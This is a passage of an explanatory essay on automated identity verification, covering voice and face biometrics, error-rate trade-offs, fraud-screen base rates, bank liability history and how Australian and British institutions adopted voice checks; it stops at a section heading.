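# Why institutions adopt fragile AI-based verification and how they respond once it is broken

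## How automated verification works and what it means to break it

Automated verification is the use of software to decide whether a person or a claim is genuine. A bank compares a caller's voice with a recording of the customer, a tax office checks a selfie against a passport photograph, and a benefit agency uses a program to flag suspicious new claims. Each of these is a verification control, an automated check that makes a judgement clerks used to make, usually faster and for less money. Some well-known controls later failed in public, either because fraudsters or reporters fooled them or because they were wrong about large numbers of honest people. The institutions that ran them reacted very differently, and some kept the check as it was. Developers of AI models now face a similar decision about their own safety controls, which are the tests, filters and restrictions meant to prevent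 harm from a model.

### From a voice to a yes or no

Voice and face checks work in much the same way. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (Kamel, Sood and colleagues, 2025) divides a voice system into training, enrolment and recognition. In training, before any customer uses the system, the developer fits a model to a large collection of speech until it can turn clips into lists of numbers that are close together for the same speaker and far apart for different speakers. At enrolment, the customer gives a few samples and the system stores the resulting numbers as a template, usually called a voiceprint. A face check may instead take its template from an identity document, such as a passport with a photo taken years earlier.

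When someone later claims to be that customer, the system converts the new sample into a list of numbers too and calculates a score for how well the two lists match. A common score is cosine similarity, (*a*·*b*) / (|*a*||*b*|) for lists *a* and *b*, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction and near 0 when they have nothing in common. The system accepts the claim if the score reaches a fixed threshold.

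A password needs no threshold, because it is either right or wrong. Two recordings of one person never agree exactly: the customer has a cold, or a cheap handset, or is standing in a bus station. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the US standards agency's rules for logging in to online services, give this noise as the reason for setting an acceptance threshold at all. Where to set it is a choice between two kinds of mistake. Suppose a bank tries out its voice check on genuine customers and on strangers, and gets these (invented) results:

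| Threshold | Strangers accepted | Genuine customers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 3% | 0.5% |
| 0.50 | 0.3% | 2% |
| 0.60 | 0.01% | 7% |

The false acceptance rate is the share of strangers the system accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of genuine customers it rejects. Moving the threshold lowers one and raises the other. Only a better model or better microphones can lower both. Researchers often summarize a system by its equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the two are equal. Banks can choose a different threshold, and most prefer one that keeps strangers out. NIST reasons that a genuine customer who fails can usually try again or use another method.

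One threshold has to serve everybody, but false rejections do not fall evenly, and some people's voice or face may fail every time. NIST's *Identity Proofing Requirements*, which govern how people first prove who they are, therefore limit the gap between demographic groups. If 0.6% of all genuine applicants fail, no group may fail at more than 0.75%. Setting a threshold to meet a target false acceptance rate was also a problem in most cases when the US Department of Homeland Security tested products that match selfies to identity documents, according to the trade-press report Biometric Update's *DHS selfie biometrics evaluation for remote IDV shows range in performance*.

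### Why a low false acceptance rate is no evidence about fakes

The strangers in these tests don't try to pass as anyone else. A laboratory collects samples from volunteers, compares each person's samples with other people's templates, and counts how often the software accepts them. Standards writers call such a volunteer a "zero-effort impostor". The FIDO Alliance, an industry association that certifies login technology, publishes its test rules in *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025). A note there explains that the attacker in this measurement just uses their own face or voice, so the rate does not measure how often a dedicated attack would succeed. The international vocabulary that the association follows has dropped the old name "impostor trials" for these comparisons because they are a poor model of what happens when real impostors try to get in.

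A real attacker does not draw a voice at random from the population. They start from recordings of the target, and the target is also where the template came from. It helps to write the three rates side by side, with *s* for the match score and *t* for the threshold:

- false acceptance rate = P(*s* ≥ *t*, given an ordinary stranger)
- false rejection rate = P(*s* < *t*, given the right person)
- attack success rate = P(*s* ≥ *t*, given a deliberate fake)

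A bank can set *t* for a false acceptance rate of one in ten thousand and still not know the attack success rate, because the test included no fakes. A stricter threshold does not solve this problem. In the extreme case, a fake's scores look just like the customer's own, and the attack success rate is 1 minus the false rejection rate at any threshold. At the strictest setting in the table above, the system would admit one stranger in ten thousand but 93% of these fakes, and the bank could reject more of them only by rejecting customers at the same rate.

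Researchers knew about this gap long before the voice checks of the 2010s. The survey by Kamel and colleagues dates the first documented attack to the 1990s, when a played-back recording was enough. *Introduction to Voice Presentation Attack Detection and Recent Advances* (Sahidullah, Delgado and colleagues, 2019) collects the early measurements. One system accepted no human impostors and rejected 7% of genuine speakers, but it accepted over 70% of synthetic speech. That test had only 20 speakers, but in a later one with about 300, two different systems accepted 81% and 86%. In another early experiment, the system accepted 89% of replayed recordings of men and all of those of women, compared with 1% and 5% of attempts without a recording. These systems and synthesisers were old, but newer verifiers have not closed the gap. *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against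 Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a verifier set to a false acceptance rate of 0.01% still accepted between 43.1% and 82.7% of voice clones, meaning synthetic speech made to sound like a particular person.

A fake is more likely to get through if the attacker can try repeatedly. NIST lets a system allow five failures in a row before it has to slow the user down, and fifty before it has to switch the biometric off (double that if the system has approved defences against fakes). A fake that passes one time in four would pass at least once in five tries with probability 1 − 0.75⁵, or about 76%. This assumes that the tries are independent, which isn't true when the same clip is played five times. The figure therefore overstates the chance of success for an attacker with one fake, but is about right for an attacker who can make new ones.

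NIST has lowered the maximum false acceptance rate it allows from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, as Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance* reported. It also holds that no such rate gives enough confidence by itself, because it "does not account for active impersonation attacks". These positions are consistent if the rate is only meant to keep out someone who picks up another person's phone. The guidelines allow biometrics only alongside a physical device, and they bar voice comparison. NIST also notes that faces and voices are not secrets. Anyone can photograph a face, and a customer who learns that a criminal has a good copy of their voice cannot easily get a new one.

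### Fakes shown to the sensor and fakes fed past it

In a presentation attack, the attacker puts a fake in front of the sensor, such as a printed photograph or a mask held up to the camera, or a recording played into the telephone. An injection attack bypasses the sensor by feeding false video or audio into the software where the camera or microphone signal should arrive. Sahidullah and colleagues identify nine points where someone could attack a voice system. They count the microphone and the transmission path behind it among the most vulnerable. Attacks at most of the other points, such as overwriting the stored voiceprint or the final decision, are ordinary computer break-ins.

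Liveness detection, the standard defence, tests whether the sensor is capturing a live person rather than a recording or a synthetic image. Some methods look for signs of a fake. For example, recording devices and loudspeakers both alter the sound of a voice, and a call that resembles an earlier one too closely is probably a replay, because nobody says a sentence exactly the same way twice. Other methods set a challenge, such as asking for a phrase the caller could not have known in advance, or shining coloured lights on the face in a random order and checking for the reflections.

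Both approaches can work well against presentation attacks, but injection attacks are harder to stop. Injected video was never shown on a screen and injected audio was never played through a loudspeaker, so the traces that reveal a physical fake may be missing. A random challenge still stops a forgery prepared beforehand, but not one that software generates in response to the challenge. NIST concludes that liveness detection gives some protection against injection, because the forged media must also look alive, but is not sufficient. Its rules therefore add checks on the equipment, such as looking for a virtual camera or a tampered phone. A bank that answers an ordinary telephone call can do little of this because it does not control the caller's microphone.

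Liveness detection products also differ in quality. Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners* reports that the best of 18 face liveness systems in a later Homeland Security test missed none of the presentation attacks. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that results varied widely across the field, which performed far worse than face matching does. A product that "has liveness detection" may therefore have a strong defence or a weak one. Liveness detection also adds errors of its own, because it too computes a score and applies a threshold. If the face match wrongly rejects 5% of genuine people and the liveness test independently wrongly rejects 5%, then 9.75% of genuine people fail at least one of them.

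### When most flags are wrong

A fraud screen is software that flags claims or transactions as suspicious. It works from features of the claim rather than comparing it with a template. NIST lists typical features: how long the applicant's phone account has existed, whether the mailing address is a virtual post office box, and how many applications have come from the same device. As before, there is a trade-off between missed fraud and false alarms, but here the rarity of fraud also matters.

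Suppose an agency receives 1,000,000 claims, of which 1% are fraudulent. Its screen catches 90% of the frauds and wrongly flags 5% of the honest claims.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Honest claims | 49,500 | 940,500 | 990,000 |
| All claims | 58,500 | 941,500 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 58,500 flags, 9,000 (about 15%) are correct. The rest fall on people who have done nothing wrong. In general, if *p* is the share of claims that are fraudulent, *d* the share of frauds that the screen detects and *f* the share of honest claims that it flags, the share of correct flags is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*). With *p* at 1%, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first unless *f* is very small. To get even half its flags right, this agency would have to cut its false alarms from 5% of honest claims to about 0.9%.

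A salesman could still describe the screen, truthfully, as 95% accurate, since it classifies 949,500 of the million claims correctly. (A screen that flagged nobody at all would be 99% accurate.)

Whether this is a bad screen depends on what happens after it flags a file. Investigators who open the 58,500 flagged files will find fraud in about one in seven, compared with one in a hundred files picked at random, so the screen saves them time. But if a flag automatically stops payment, 49,500 people will not receive money they are entitled to. NIST's rules require a redress procedure for people to contest a failed fraud check, and with numbers like these it has to be able to handle tens of thousands of cases.

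### Broken, and then what

From here on, a verification control is broken when somebody has shown that it accepts deliberate fakes, or that it is wrong about genuine people too often for its purpose. Only the first kind of failure requires an adversary. A single reporter with a cloned voice can show that a phone line accepts fakes, though one success does not establish how often the attack works. Showing that a fraud screen wrongs honest claimants requires counting what happened to the people it flagged, and the agency that holds the records may be reluctant to do that. The purpose matters because an error rate that is tolerable when the screen only sorts files can be too high when it stops payments.

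Once a control is broken, the institution can retain, patch or withdraw it. A retained control stays as it was, whether the institution disputes the finding, accepts the risk or does nothing. A patched control stays in use with changes, such as a higher threshold, added liveness detection, human review of flagged cases, or layered security, where the institution uses several checks together so that passing one is not enough. A withdrawn control is no longer in use, whatever the stated reason. The same control can be retained at first, then patched, and later withdrawn.

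The controls discussed here were also fragile, meaning that they worked adequately in ordinary use but failed when someone tried to beat them or when conditions changed. Ordinary use is a poor guide to whether a control is fragile. Genuine customers call and get through, the occasional stranger fails, and the manager's figures look healthy. The system logs a successful fake as a genuine customer, and the mistake goes unnoticed at least until the real customer sees that money is missing.

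All of this can happen without any change to the control itself. NIST expects login methods to become less resistant to attack as threats evolve. Kamel and colleagues write that by the early 2020s, impersonating someone's voice required only seconds of recording, down from hours. A voiceprint enrolled ten years earlier had not deteriorated, but the copies had become much better. Fraud screens can fail even without an attacker if the applicant population changes. NIST names that population as perhaps the most important influence on how well fraud checks work. If the agency in the example moves its screen to a programme where only 0.1% of claims are fraudulent, with the same detection rate and 5% false-alarm rate, it will flag 900 frauds and 49,950 honest claimants, so fewer than 2% of its flags will be right.

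## Who pays when a check fails: what earlier bank fraud taught, 1988 to 2016

Whoever runs a verification check decides how many fakes it admits and how many genuine people it turns away, but other people may bear the harm from both kinds of mistake. Economists of computer security think this explains much of why weak checks survive. Their best-known evidence comes from cash machines in the 1980s and early 1990s, when British and American banks used similar technology but had opposite rules about the burden of proof.

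### Cash machines under two burdens of proof

In *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson investigated how thieves had robbed cash machines. He interviewed former bank employees and criminals and read victims' statements. Most of the frauds came from blunders in building and running the systems, not from the skilled code-breaking the industry had prepared for.

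By his account, the American rule dates from a case in which a New York court believed a customer who denied making a withdrawal, although Citibank's experts insisted she must have made it. Federal Reserve regulations required banks to refund every disputed transaction unless they could prove the customer had committed fraud. Some customers took advantage of this, which cost the average bank about $15,000 a year. British banks denied that their machines could be wrong and told people who complained of "phantom withdrawals" that they were lying or mistaken, or that a friend or relative had robbed them.

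Customers could hardly win that argument because the bank held the records, and a few were prosecuted. The 1994 version of *Why Cryptosystems Fail* describes a Sheffield police sergeant who was charged with theft in November 1988, after a phantom withdrawal on a card he had confiscated from a suspect. His colleagues traced the woman who had used the machine next, and her testimony cleared him. In 1985, a teenage girl in Ashton had pleaded guilty to stealing £40 from her father because her lawyers told her she had no defence. There had been no theft; the bank had made a clerical error and then tried to cover it up.

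Anderson claims that the British rule also made the banks worse at security. Banks dismissed about 1% of their staff every year for disciplinary reasons, often for petty theft. Employees who knew that branches brushed complaints aside also knew they were unlikely to be caught. Most of these thefts appeared as withdrawals near the victim's home. The banks reasoned that a computer fault would scatter errors across the country, so they blamed careless cardholders for the local pattern, and theft by their own staff made them more confident in the machines. Central records of complaints might have corrected this, but nobody kept them. In June 1992 the responsible minister put errors at no more than two in the three million transactions made each day. Under pressure from a lawsuit, the estimate rose to 1 in 250,000, then 1 in 100,000, then 1 in 34,000. Anderson himself guessed 1 in 10,000.

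Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) drew a general rule from the case: problems can be expected when the party able to protect a system is not the one that suffers when it fails. He added Norway and the Netherlands to the countries where customers carried the burden of proof and banks grew careless. American banks, he wrote, spent less on security but had much less fraud. Anderson and Moore's *The Economics of Information Security* (2006) calls this a moral hazard effect, in which people take less care because someone else bears the cost. It cites an older legal principle that liability should fall on whoever can best manage the risk. The same principle underlies proposals to make AI developers liable for harm their models cause.

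The evidence for this comparison is thin. The 2001 paper gives no figures for fraud or spending in any of the four countries. Anderson had studied British cash machines as an expert for hundreds of plaintiffs suing the banks, which gave him access to evidence but also meant he was working for one side. American banks were not especially careful either. Visa and Mastercard expected members to guard their encryption keys in a "security module", roughly a computer in a safe. Of at least 1,000 American banks that did their own processing, only about 300 had installed one by late 1990. Many others encrypted PINs in ordinary software, so their programmers could learn the keys.

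This can still fit the theory. If hardly any real thefts involved stolen keys, a bank that pays for its losses may sensibly skip the module and install video cameras, which help to resolve disputes. Many American banks did so. But then both high and low spending can count as care, and only good fraud figures could settle the question.

Banks may also choose a technology because it shifts losses to someone else. Anderson argued in *Liability and Computer Security* (1994) that many security systems are at least as much about shedding liability as about reducing risk. If a customer disputed a handwritten instruction, a British bank had to prove that it was authentic. The move to telephone banking gave banks an opportunity to shift fraud losses to customers. Gladman and his co-authors warned in 2000 that some banks' terms for telephone and online banking could make customers liable for transactions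 they had never authorised. *Who Carries the Risk of Fraud in Online and Internet Banking?*, from the British policy research foundation FIPR, found that in the worst case the customer would pay even after proving fraud. By 2008 the industry's Banking Code protected customers who had been honest and reasonably careful, but it set no minimum standard for the banks' own systems. Virus Bulletin's *Users divided about customer liability for online fraud losses* (2008) quotes the bankers' association calling such standards a commercial matter for each bank.

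### What buyers cannot see

A bank that does pay for its losses still has to find a product that works. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used second-hand cars to show how a market can fail when only the sellers know the quality of what they are selling. In Anderson's version, the market has 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 "lemons" worth $1,000 each. Buyers can't tell them apart, so they offer the average, $2,000. No owner of a good car will sell at that price. Once buyers notice that they are getting only lemons, the price drops to $1,000.

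Buyers of security products have the same problem. A vendor of voice recognition can quote a low false acceptance rate, which leaves the attack success rate unknown. If one vendor spends two years hardening its product against fakes and another does not, both can make the same claims, and the second can charge less. Anderson and Moore add that in many cases even the vendor does not know how secure its software is. Strictly, that is no longer Akerlof's problem, because the seller is not hiding anything, but the result is the same, since buyers will not pay extra for quality that nobody can measure.

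Expert advice did not help the cash-machine banks much. Anderson had seen a report on a national network by an inspector from an eminent accountancy firm who did not understand what encryption was. Under communications security, the inspector wrote that the junction box was locked well enough to keep vagrants out. The 1994 version mentions a network of more than 40 banks that protected PINs for five years with a Caesar cipher, a simple code that shifts every character by a fixed amount. None of the banks' auditors or consultants raised the alarm. Managers often bought products they knew to be poor from big-name suppliers because they were then less likely to lose their jobs when something went wrong.

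Certification is the usual remedy, and here too it matters who pays. Under the American "Orange Book" scheme, the government evaluated products for its own use. Under the later European and international schemes, the vendor paid for the evaluation and so had a reason to look for the laboratory that would ask the fewest questions. Anderson had worked on about half a dozen disputed cases, and the newer approach had not proved satisfactory in any of them. The Homeland Security tests of face liveness products are closer to the Orange Book because a public body ran them, and they revealed differences in quality that buyers could not have learned from marketing material.

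### "Someone will break it" and "we have seen no fraud"

Herley (2016) points out in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that a successful attack can show that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that it is secure. If a researcher warns a bank that someone will break its voice check, five years without a break don't refute the warning, because it gave no date. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, had used a password of six lower-case letters at a major online shop for fifteen years without incident, but this didn't refute the claim that such passwords are unsafe. He worries mainly about wasted effort, because a newly imagined attack can justify adding a precaution while no evidence can justify removing one. The list of precautions therefore keeps growing, and nobody can tell which of them matter.

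A manager with a limited budget therefore has good reason to discount warnings. But the usual reply, that the bank has seen no fraud, is also weak evidence unless the bank knows how many attempts criminals have made. If they make *m* independent attempts and each succeeds with probability *a*, the chance that none succeeds is (1 − *a*)^*m*. When *a* is one half and *m* is ten, that chance is about one in a thousand, so a clean record after ten attempts would be good evidence that *a* is lower than one half. If nobody has tried, the record will be clean however weak the check is. The bank knows how many calls it has answered, but not how many of them were attempts at fraud.

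Anderson reported that in many countries organised crime ignored cash machines for years and losses stayed low, but once it took an interest the effect was dramatic.

Voice checks also violate Herley's assumption that everyone recognises a bad outcome when it happens. A bank whose system has logged an impostor as the customer doesn't know that fraud has occurred, and it will never find out if it disbelieves the real customer's complaint.

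He proposes stating the conditions under which a claim should make an observable difference. The claim "Criminals will clone voices" is untestable, but a bank can use consenting employees to test the claim that "clones made from a minute of speech will pass this check more than one time in ten." Neither party to the sale has much reason to run that test, because the vendor might lose the contract and the manager might have to act on the result.

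### Why the easy scheme wins

Even a buyer who knows which check is safest may not choose it. In *The Quest to Replace Passwords* (2012), Bonneau, Herley and colleagues rated 35 alternatives to passwords on 25 benefits covering usability, security and "deployability", which roughly means how cheaply and easily people can put a scheme to use. Most beat passwords on security, and one, a card reader, earned every security benefit, but all 35 did worse than passwords on deployability.

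They admit that the result is partly built in, because four of the six deployability benefits use passwords as the yardstick. But they say the real world has the same bias. Replacing an installed system costs money, and a small gain in security often doesn't justify the expense. Websites that compete for users are reluctant to annoy them with something harder to use. An employer or a government office can impose a safer but clumsier scheme because its users have nowhere else to go.

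Bonneau and colleagues rated ways of logging in to websites, and biometrics did badly on both security and deployability when people used them at home with nobody supervising the sensor. They cite an estimate that voice offers an effective 11.7 bits of variety, or about 3,300 possibilities, fewer than the 10,000 of a four-digit PIN. But only the biometric schemes spared users from both remembering a secret and carrying a device. On a telephone line, the main obstacle to deployment also disappears because every caller already has a microphone, so a bank could add a voice check without sending its customers anything.

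Safer schemes can eventually gain acceptance. Gardner (2026) reports that this is now happening with passkeys, which use a secret key held on the customer's own device. *Is FIDO2 the Kingslayer of User Authentication?* scored the standard behind passkeys above every existing alternative to passwords on the 2012 paper's list of benefits. One of that paper's authors had designed a forerunner in 2011, so acceptance took about fifteen years.

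### A simple rule for adoption

These pieces fit into one inequality. An institution gains from an automated check if

calls × saving per call > successful impersonations × loss per case × share of the loss that it bears

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a bank takes 10 million calls a year and saves 50p on each, for a total of £5 million. Impostors get through 2,000 times and take £4,000 each time, for a total of £8 million.

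| Share of the loss the bank bears | Fraud cost to the bank | Bank's net gain | Net gain to bank and victims together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | £8.0m | −£3.0m | −£3.0m |
| 50% | £4.0m | £1.0m | −£3.0m |
| 10% | £0.8m | £4.2m | −£3.0m |
| 0% | £0 | £5.0m | −£3.0m |

The bank breaks even when its share of the losses is 62.5%. Below that, it should adopt the check if it cares only about its own accounts, even though the check costs the bank and victims together £3 million a year. When the share is near zero, so is the right-hand side. Even a small saving then justifies adoption however many impostors get in, and the bank has no financial reason to count them.

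A bank that bears the whole loss can still choose wrongly, because it has to estimate the number of successful impersonations before it buys. The vendor's tests included no fakes and the bank's own record is clean, so the estimate may well be close to zero. At zero, the rule favours adoption whatever share of the loss the bank bears. The saving is much easier to forecast. A call centre can time how long its staff spend on security questions, and the Australian tax office counted savings of this sort from its voice line. Liability matters more after adoption. As voice clones improve, a bank that refunds its customers sees the cost rise in its own accounts, and at some point that cost exceeds the saving, but a bank that refunds nobody may never notice the change.

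The rule leaves out the price of the product and the fraud that the old check let through. Thieves could answer security questions too, so only the additional impersonations should count against the new check. The rule also omits the genuine people whom the check turns away, who need a separate inequality with its own share. The fraud screen in the earlier example flagged 49,500 honest claimants. If stopping their payments costs the agency nothing, the screen will look worthwhile to the agency however many false alarms it raises.

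### Who bears the loss now

Both countries now put most of the loss from unauthorised payments on the bank. Britain's Payment Services Regulations 2017 require the bank to refund the customer, less up to £35 in some cases, unless the customer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. The bank must prove the fraud or negligence, and its record that someone used the right credentials is not necessarily enough. British banks could not have used their phantom-withdrawal defence under such a rule. In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, which predates the Citibank judgment, also puts the burden of proof on the bank. It limits a consumer's loss to $50 if they promptly report a lost or stolen card, and usually to $500 if they are slower, though they can lose more if they leave fraud on a statement unreported for more than 60 days. If an impostor talks their way past a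 voice check and empties a consumer's account, the bank should therefore bear nearly all of the loss.

In practice it can be lower. Schneier's *Eliminating Externalities in Financial Security* describes an American couple who wrote 19 letters disputing a debt for stolen funds. They began repaying it in late 2007 after the bank threatened foreclosure, and they sued the bank, partly for protecting their account with only a user name and password. The law also treats customers differently if a fraudster, perhaps with a cloned voice, persuades them to send the money themselves, because they authorised the payment. Britain has made banks refund many of these victims since October 2024, but the American act does not cover them.

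Public agencies have no equivalent general rule. When a tax office sends a refund to an impostor, taxpayers cover the loss, and the officials who chose the check lose nothing personally. A genuine claimant whom an agency rejects goes without the money until a review or appeal corrects the decision, and may get no compensation for the delay. The British government can recover an overpayment of Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age, even when its own mistake caused it. Courts and ombudsmen can make agencies bear some of these costs, but most agencies bear a far smaller share of the harm from their errors than banks do.

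### Reputation, insurance and regulation

If liability explains how careful institutions are, the most careful should be a bank that refunds its customers and can recognise a fake afterwards, and the least careful should be an agency whose claimants bear the consequences of its errors. That prediction could fail if something else also makes institutions careful.

Concern for reputation can push an institution to fix a broken check if outsiders hear about failures and customers can leave. Anderson and Moore cite research in which public disclosure of flaws led software companies to fix them faster, although attacks also increased. But the same concern can make an institution deny everything, as the British banks did while they could dispute each complaint separately. Reputation also puts less pressure on a tax office, because taxpayers who lose confidence in it can't switch to another.

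In principle, insurers could inspect a firm's checks and charge more to cover weak ones. Anderson and Moore explain that this market stayed small because one flaw in a product used by many firms brings claims from all of them at once, which insurers dislike. A cloning tool that defeats a popular voice-verification product would have the same effect.

Regulation looks more promising, at least when it is compulsory. A recent letter from Senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren (Senate Finance Committee, 2026) describes thieves who opened brokerage accounts in other people's names and transferred the victims' investments into them. In March 2023 FINRA, which regulates American brokers, recommended that firms alert customers to outgoing transfers. More than three years later, Citi and Wells Fargo still sent no alerts. Fidelity and Vanguard already let customers lock their accounts against transfers,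 and three more brokers promised customer-controlled locks after the senators' offices inquired. Charles Schwab would not confirm any plans in writing. Japan, by contrast, ordered its securities firms to require passkeys by July 1, 2026, and they upgraded quickly. The senators chose examples that support the binding rule they want, and an alert is a different measure from a passkey. But alerts are also much simpler, and the American firms had three years to adopt them.

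Regulators can also create the weakness. Transfers between American brokers are fast because brokers used to obstruct customers who wanted to leave, and regulators responded with strict deadlines. The customer's existing broker now has one business day to object to a transfer request, and no rule requires it to ask the customer first.

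## Voice recognition on telephone lines, 2009 to 2021

Centrelink, which pays welfare benefits in Australia, was taking 28 million calls a year in 2009. Many were simple, regular enquiries that a computer could have answered after identifying the caller, but a good number of those callers couldn't remember their PINs. In May 2009 the agency began to recognise callers by voice. In iTnews' *Centrelink boosts self-service with voice biometrics*, the project manager, Ross Summerfield, called the voice "a credential you are unlikely to forget".

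The system cost A$2 million, or about seven cents per call when spread over one year's calls. It combined the results of two recognisers, one from the Queensland University of Technology and one from the American company Nuance, which later supplied the Australian tax office, HSBC and Lloyds. Centrelink had run a pilot for almost two years and hired outside auditors, but on launch day Summerfield said it was too early to give accuracy figures. He said about 1% of customers cannot use a typical voice system. Centrelink would pass those customers to its staff, and it kept PINs for anyone who preferred them.

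Centrelink callers at first had to speak a random series of digits, according to SecureIDNews' *Australian welfare system implementing biometrics* (2009). A recording of an earlier call is of little use against such a prompt. By 2020 callers repeated a fixed sentence, "In Australia my voice identifies me", which is easier for them but tells an attacker in advance which words to prepare. Services Australia, which by then ran Centrelink, called a voiceprint "the strongest level of security available" for phone calls, according to iTnews' *Services Australia's voice biometrics library passes 1.2 million* (2020).

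### Forty seconds a caller

The Australian Taxation Office followed in September 2014, and its reasons are easier to quantify. Nuance (2015) announced that the office received about nine million calls a year, staff had to verify the caller in around 75% of them, and this took about 75,000 hours. That works out to 6.75 million checks of 40 seconds each. Repeat callers who used their voice spent 40 to 45 seconds less with an agent, so voice recognition seems to have eliminated nearly all the time spent on verification. Computerworld reported that by February 2018 the saving was 48 seconds a call and the office held 3.4 million voiceprints, or one for every seven Australians.

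Under the adoption rule, these savings must exceed the agency's share of the losses from impersonation. Suppose an hour of an agent's time costs A$50 and each successful impostor takes A$10,000. The 75,000 hours are then worth A$3.75 million a year, and 375 successful impersonations, or one for every 18,000 checks, would cancel the saving. Both amounts are assumptions, though the first is close to one vendor's estimate of $1 a minute, reported by IT Brief Australia.

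The true saving was probably smaller. A later account in CIO attributes the 75,000 hours to agents and customers together, and if that figure counts the time of both people on each call, only half of it was paid staff time. Many callers also never enrolled. The office had made 4.8 million successful voice verifications by February 2018, some of them in its mobile app, where no agent was waiting. Even if each verification saved 48 seconds, the total would be 64,000 hours over roughly three and a half years.

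| Basis of the estimate | Agent hours saved a year | Value at A$50 an hour | Impersonations a year that cancel it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice removes all 75,000 hours | 75,000 | A$3.75m | 375 |
| Half of those hours were the customers' | 37,500 | A$1.88m | 188 |
| Verifications up to February 2018, at 48 seconds each | 18,700 | A$0.94m | 94 |

A Nuance executive said in CX Central's *Australian Tax Office implements Voice Biometrics to deliver a range of improvements* that a call centre with five million calls a year saved an average of $2 million. At that rate, nine million calls would save $3.6 million, which is close to the top row. But according to the same article, the software cuts a couple of minutes from each call. Two minutes on five million calls is about 167,000 hours, so a saving of $2 million would value an agent's time at $12 an hour. At least one of these figures must be imprecise,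 unless few of the callers used the system.

The last column of the table also assumes that the tax office bears the whole loss. If only a tenth of the loss counted against the budget that gained from shorter calls, the number in the top row would rise to 3,750. The price of the software may also have had little influence on the decision, because the office obtained it through a network contract with the telecoms company Optus. iTnews' *ATO's network services deal climbs to $960m* reports that the contract's total value had reached A$960 million.

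### What the voice replaced

Voice recognition is fairly compared with the checks it replaced, which were poor. The Paypers' *HSBC and First Direct roll out biometric security to UK customers* (2016) reported research, released alongside HSBC's launch, which found that one person in three used the same password for most of their accounts and 54% rarely changed theirs. *Fraud The Facts 2021* (2021), the annual count by the British banking trade body UK Finance, explains that criminals often tricked customers into revealing their security details and then used them to convince the bank's telephone operator. It also warns customers that a caller who knows their mother's maiden name may still be a fraudster, though banks that relied on security questions had been accepting much the same evidence from callers.

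British losses from telephone banking fraud rose from £16.8 million in 2014 to £32.3 million in 2015, and the number of cases doubled to 11,380. A bank that chose a voice check in early 2016 could therefore expect it to reduce fraud as well as save time. A check with a low false acceptance rate would keep out a thief who had a stolen PIN but did not sound like the customer.

Institutions kept their old security questions after adding voice recognition. According to HSBC's *Voice ID* page, the bank transfers customers on noisy lines to an agent who asks security questions. The tax office and Lloyds also kept questions for people who did not enrol. Passing either check could therefore be enough, whereas layered security requires passing both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of determined impostors can pass the questions and 10% can pass the voice check. An impostor who can try the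 voice check first and then the questions gets in 28% of the time, compared with 20% when the bank used only questions. The figure would be lower if agents treated a failed voice check as a warning and asked harder questions.

### Unique as a fingerprint

HSBC launched Voice ID in February 2016, as part of a plan to offer voice and fingerprint checks to 15 million British customers. Warren Buckley, the bank's head of contact centres, said in the announcement, "Like a fingerprint, our voice is unique." The software checked over 100 identifiers, including the speed of speech and the shape of the larynx, and would work even if the customer had a cold. Buckley also said that customers got frustrated when they forgot their PINs and that having one fewer number to remember would speed up the call. Customers who signed up gave their account details and date of birth and then said "My voice is my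 password".

Lloyds Banking Group chose the same sentence. It also advertised that its system analysed over 100 characteristics, according to Scottish Financial News' *Voice ID launches to customers of Lloyds, Halifax and Bank of Scotland*, and Lloyds Bank's *Voice ID* page told customers that these were "like your fingerprint". Nuance supplied both banks, which explains the resemblance. Biometric Update's *Nuance working with HSBC on UK roll out of voice biometrics solution* cites a Nuance manager who said that half of the 100 characteristics were physical, such as the vocal tract or a chipped tooth. The number advertised for the Australian tax office was more than 140.

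None of this establishes how often the check is wrong. A voice may well be unique, but many others may be similar enough to score above the threshold. The number of characteristics doesn't establish the error rate either, because some vary together (a person with a large larynx usually has a low pitch) and an impersonator can copy others, such as speed and accent. The launch statements would have been more informative with a false acceptance rate, and even more so with an attack success rate.

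Nuance's head of security told Scottish Financial News that it is inherently harder for a fraudster to replicate a voice than to obtain a password. This was reasonable in 2016, when most criminals had lists of stolen passwords but no practical way to copy a stranger's voice. The argument depended on the tools criminals had at the time, but the banks advertised the difficulty of copying a voice as a property of the human voice.

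### What 50,000 customers can show

Lloyds tested its service on more than 50,000 customers before launch to make sure it would work for a diverse customer base, including vulnerable people. Some other banks had done much less testing. National Australia Bank, for example, launched a voice check in June 2009 after a pilot with 2,000 branch staff in May, Electronic Payments International reported.

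A pilot of that size can measure false rejections precisely. If the system rejects 2% of genuine customers, a sample of 50,000 gives the rate to within about 0.1 of a percentage point. Even for a group of 500 people, perhaps with a particular speech impairment, the margin is only a little over one point. Lloyds could also have compared every recording with everyone else's voiceprint, giving about 1.25 billion pairs of strangers, easily enough to measure a false acceptance rate of one in ten thousand.

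A pilot with genuine customers can't measure how often attacks succeed, even if it is enlarged to 500,000 people. The bank could estimate this by asking 30 employees to each let a sibling or a hired mimic try to get into a test account. If all 30 attempts failed, the bank could be 95% confident that such attempts succeed less than about 10% of the time. Lloyds said it had done other testing but did not describe it, so it may have tried something like this.

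Centrelink hired a security firm, PureHack, to make sure its customers' biometric data was safe. Securing the data helps protect against someone who breaks into the computer, but an impostor on the telephone doesn't need the stored voiceprint.

### The twin who got in on the eighth try

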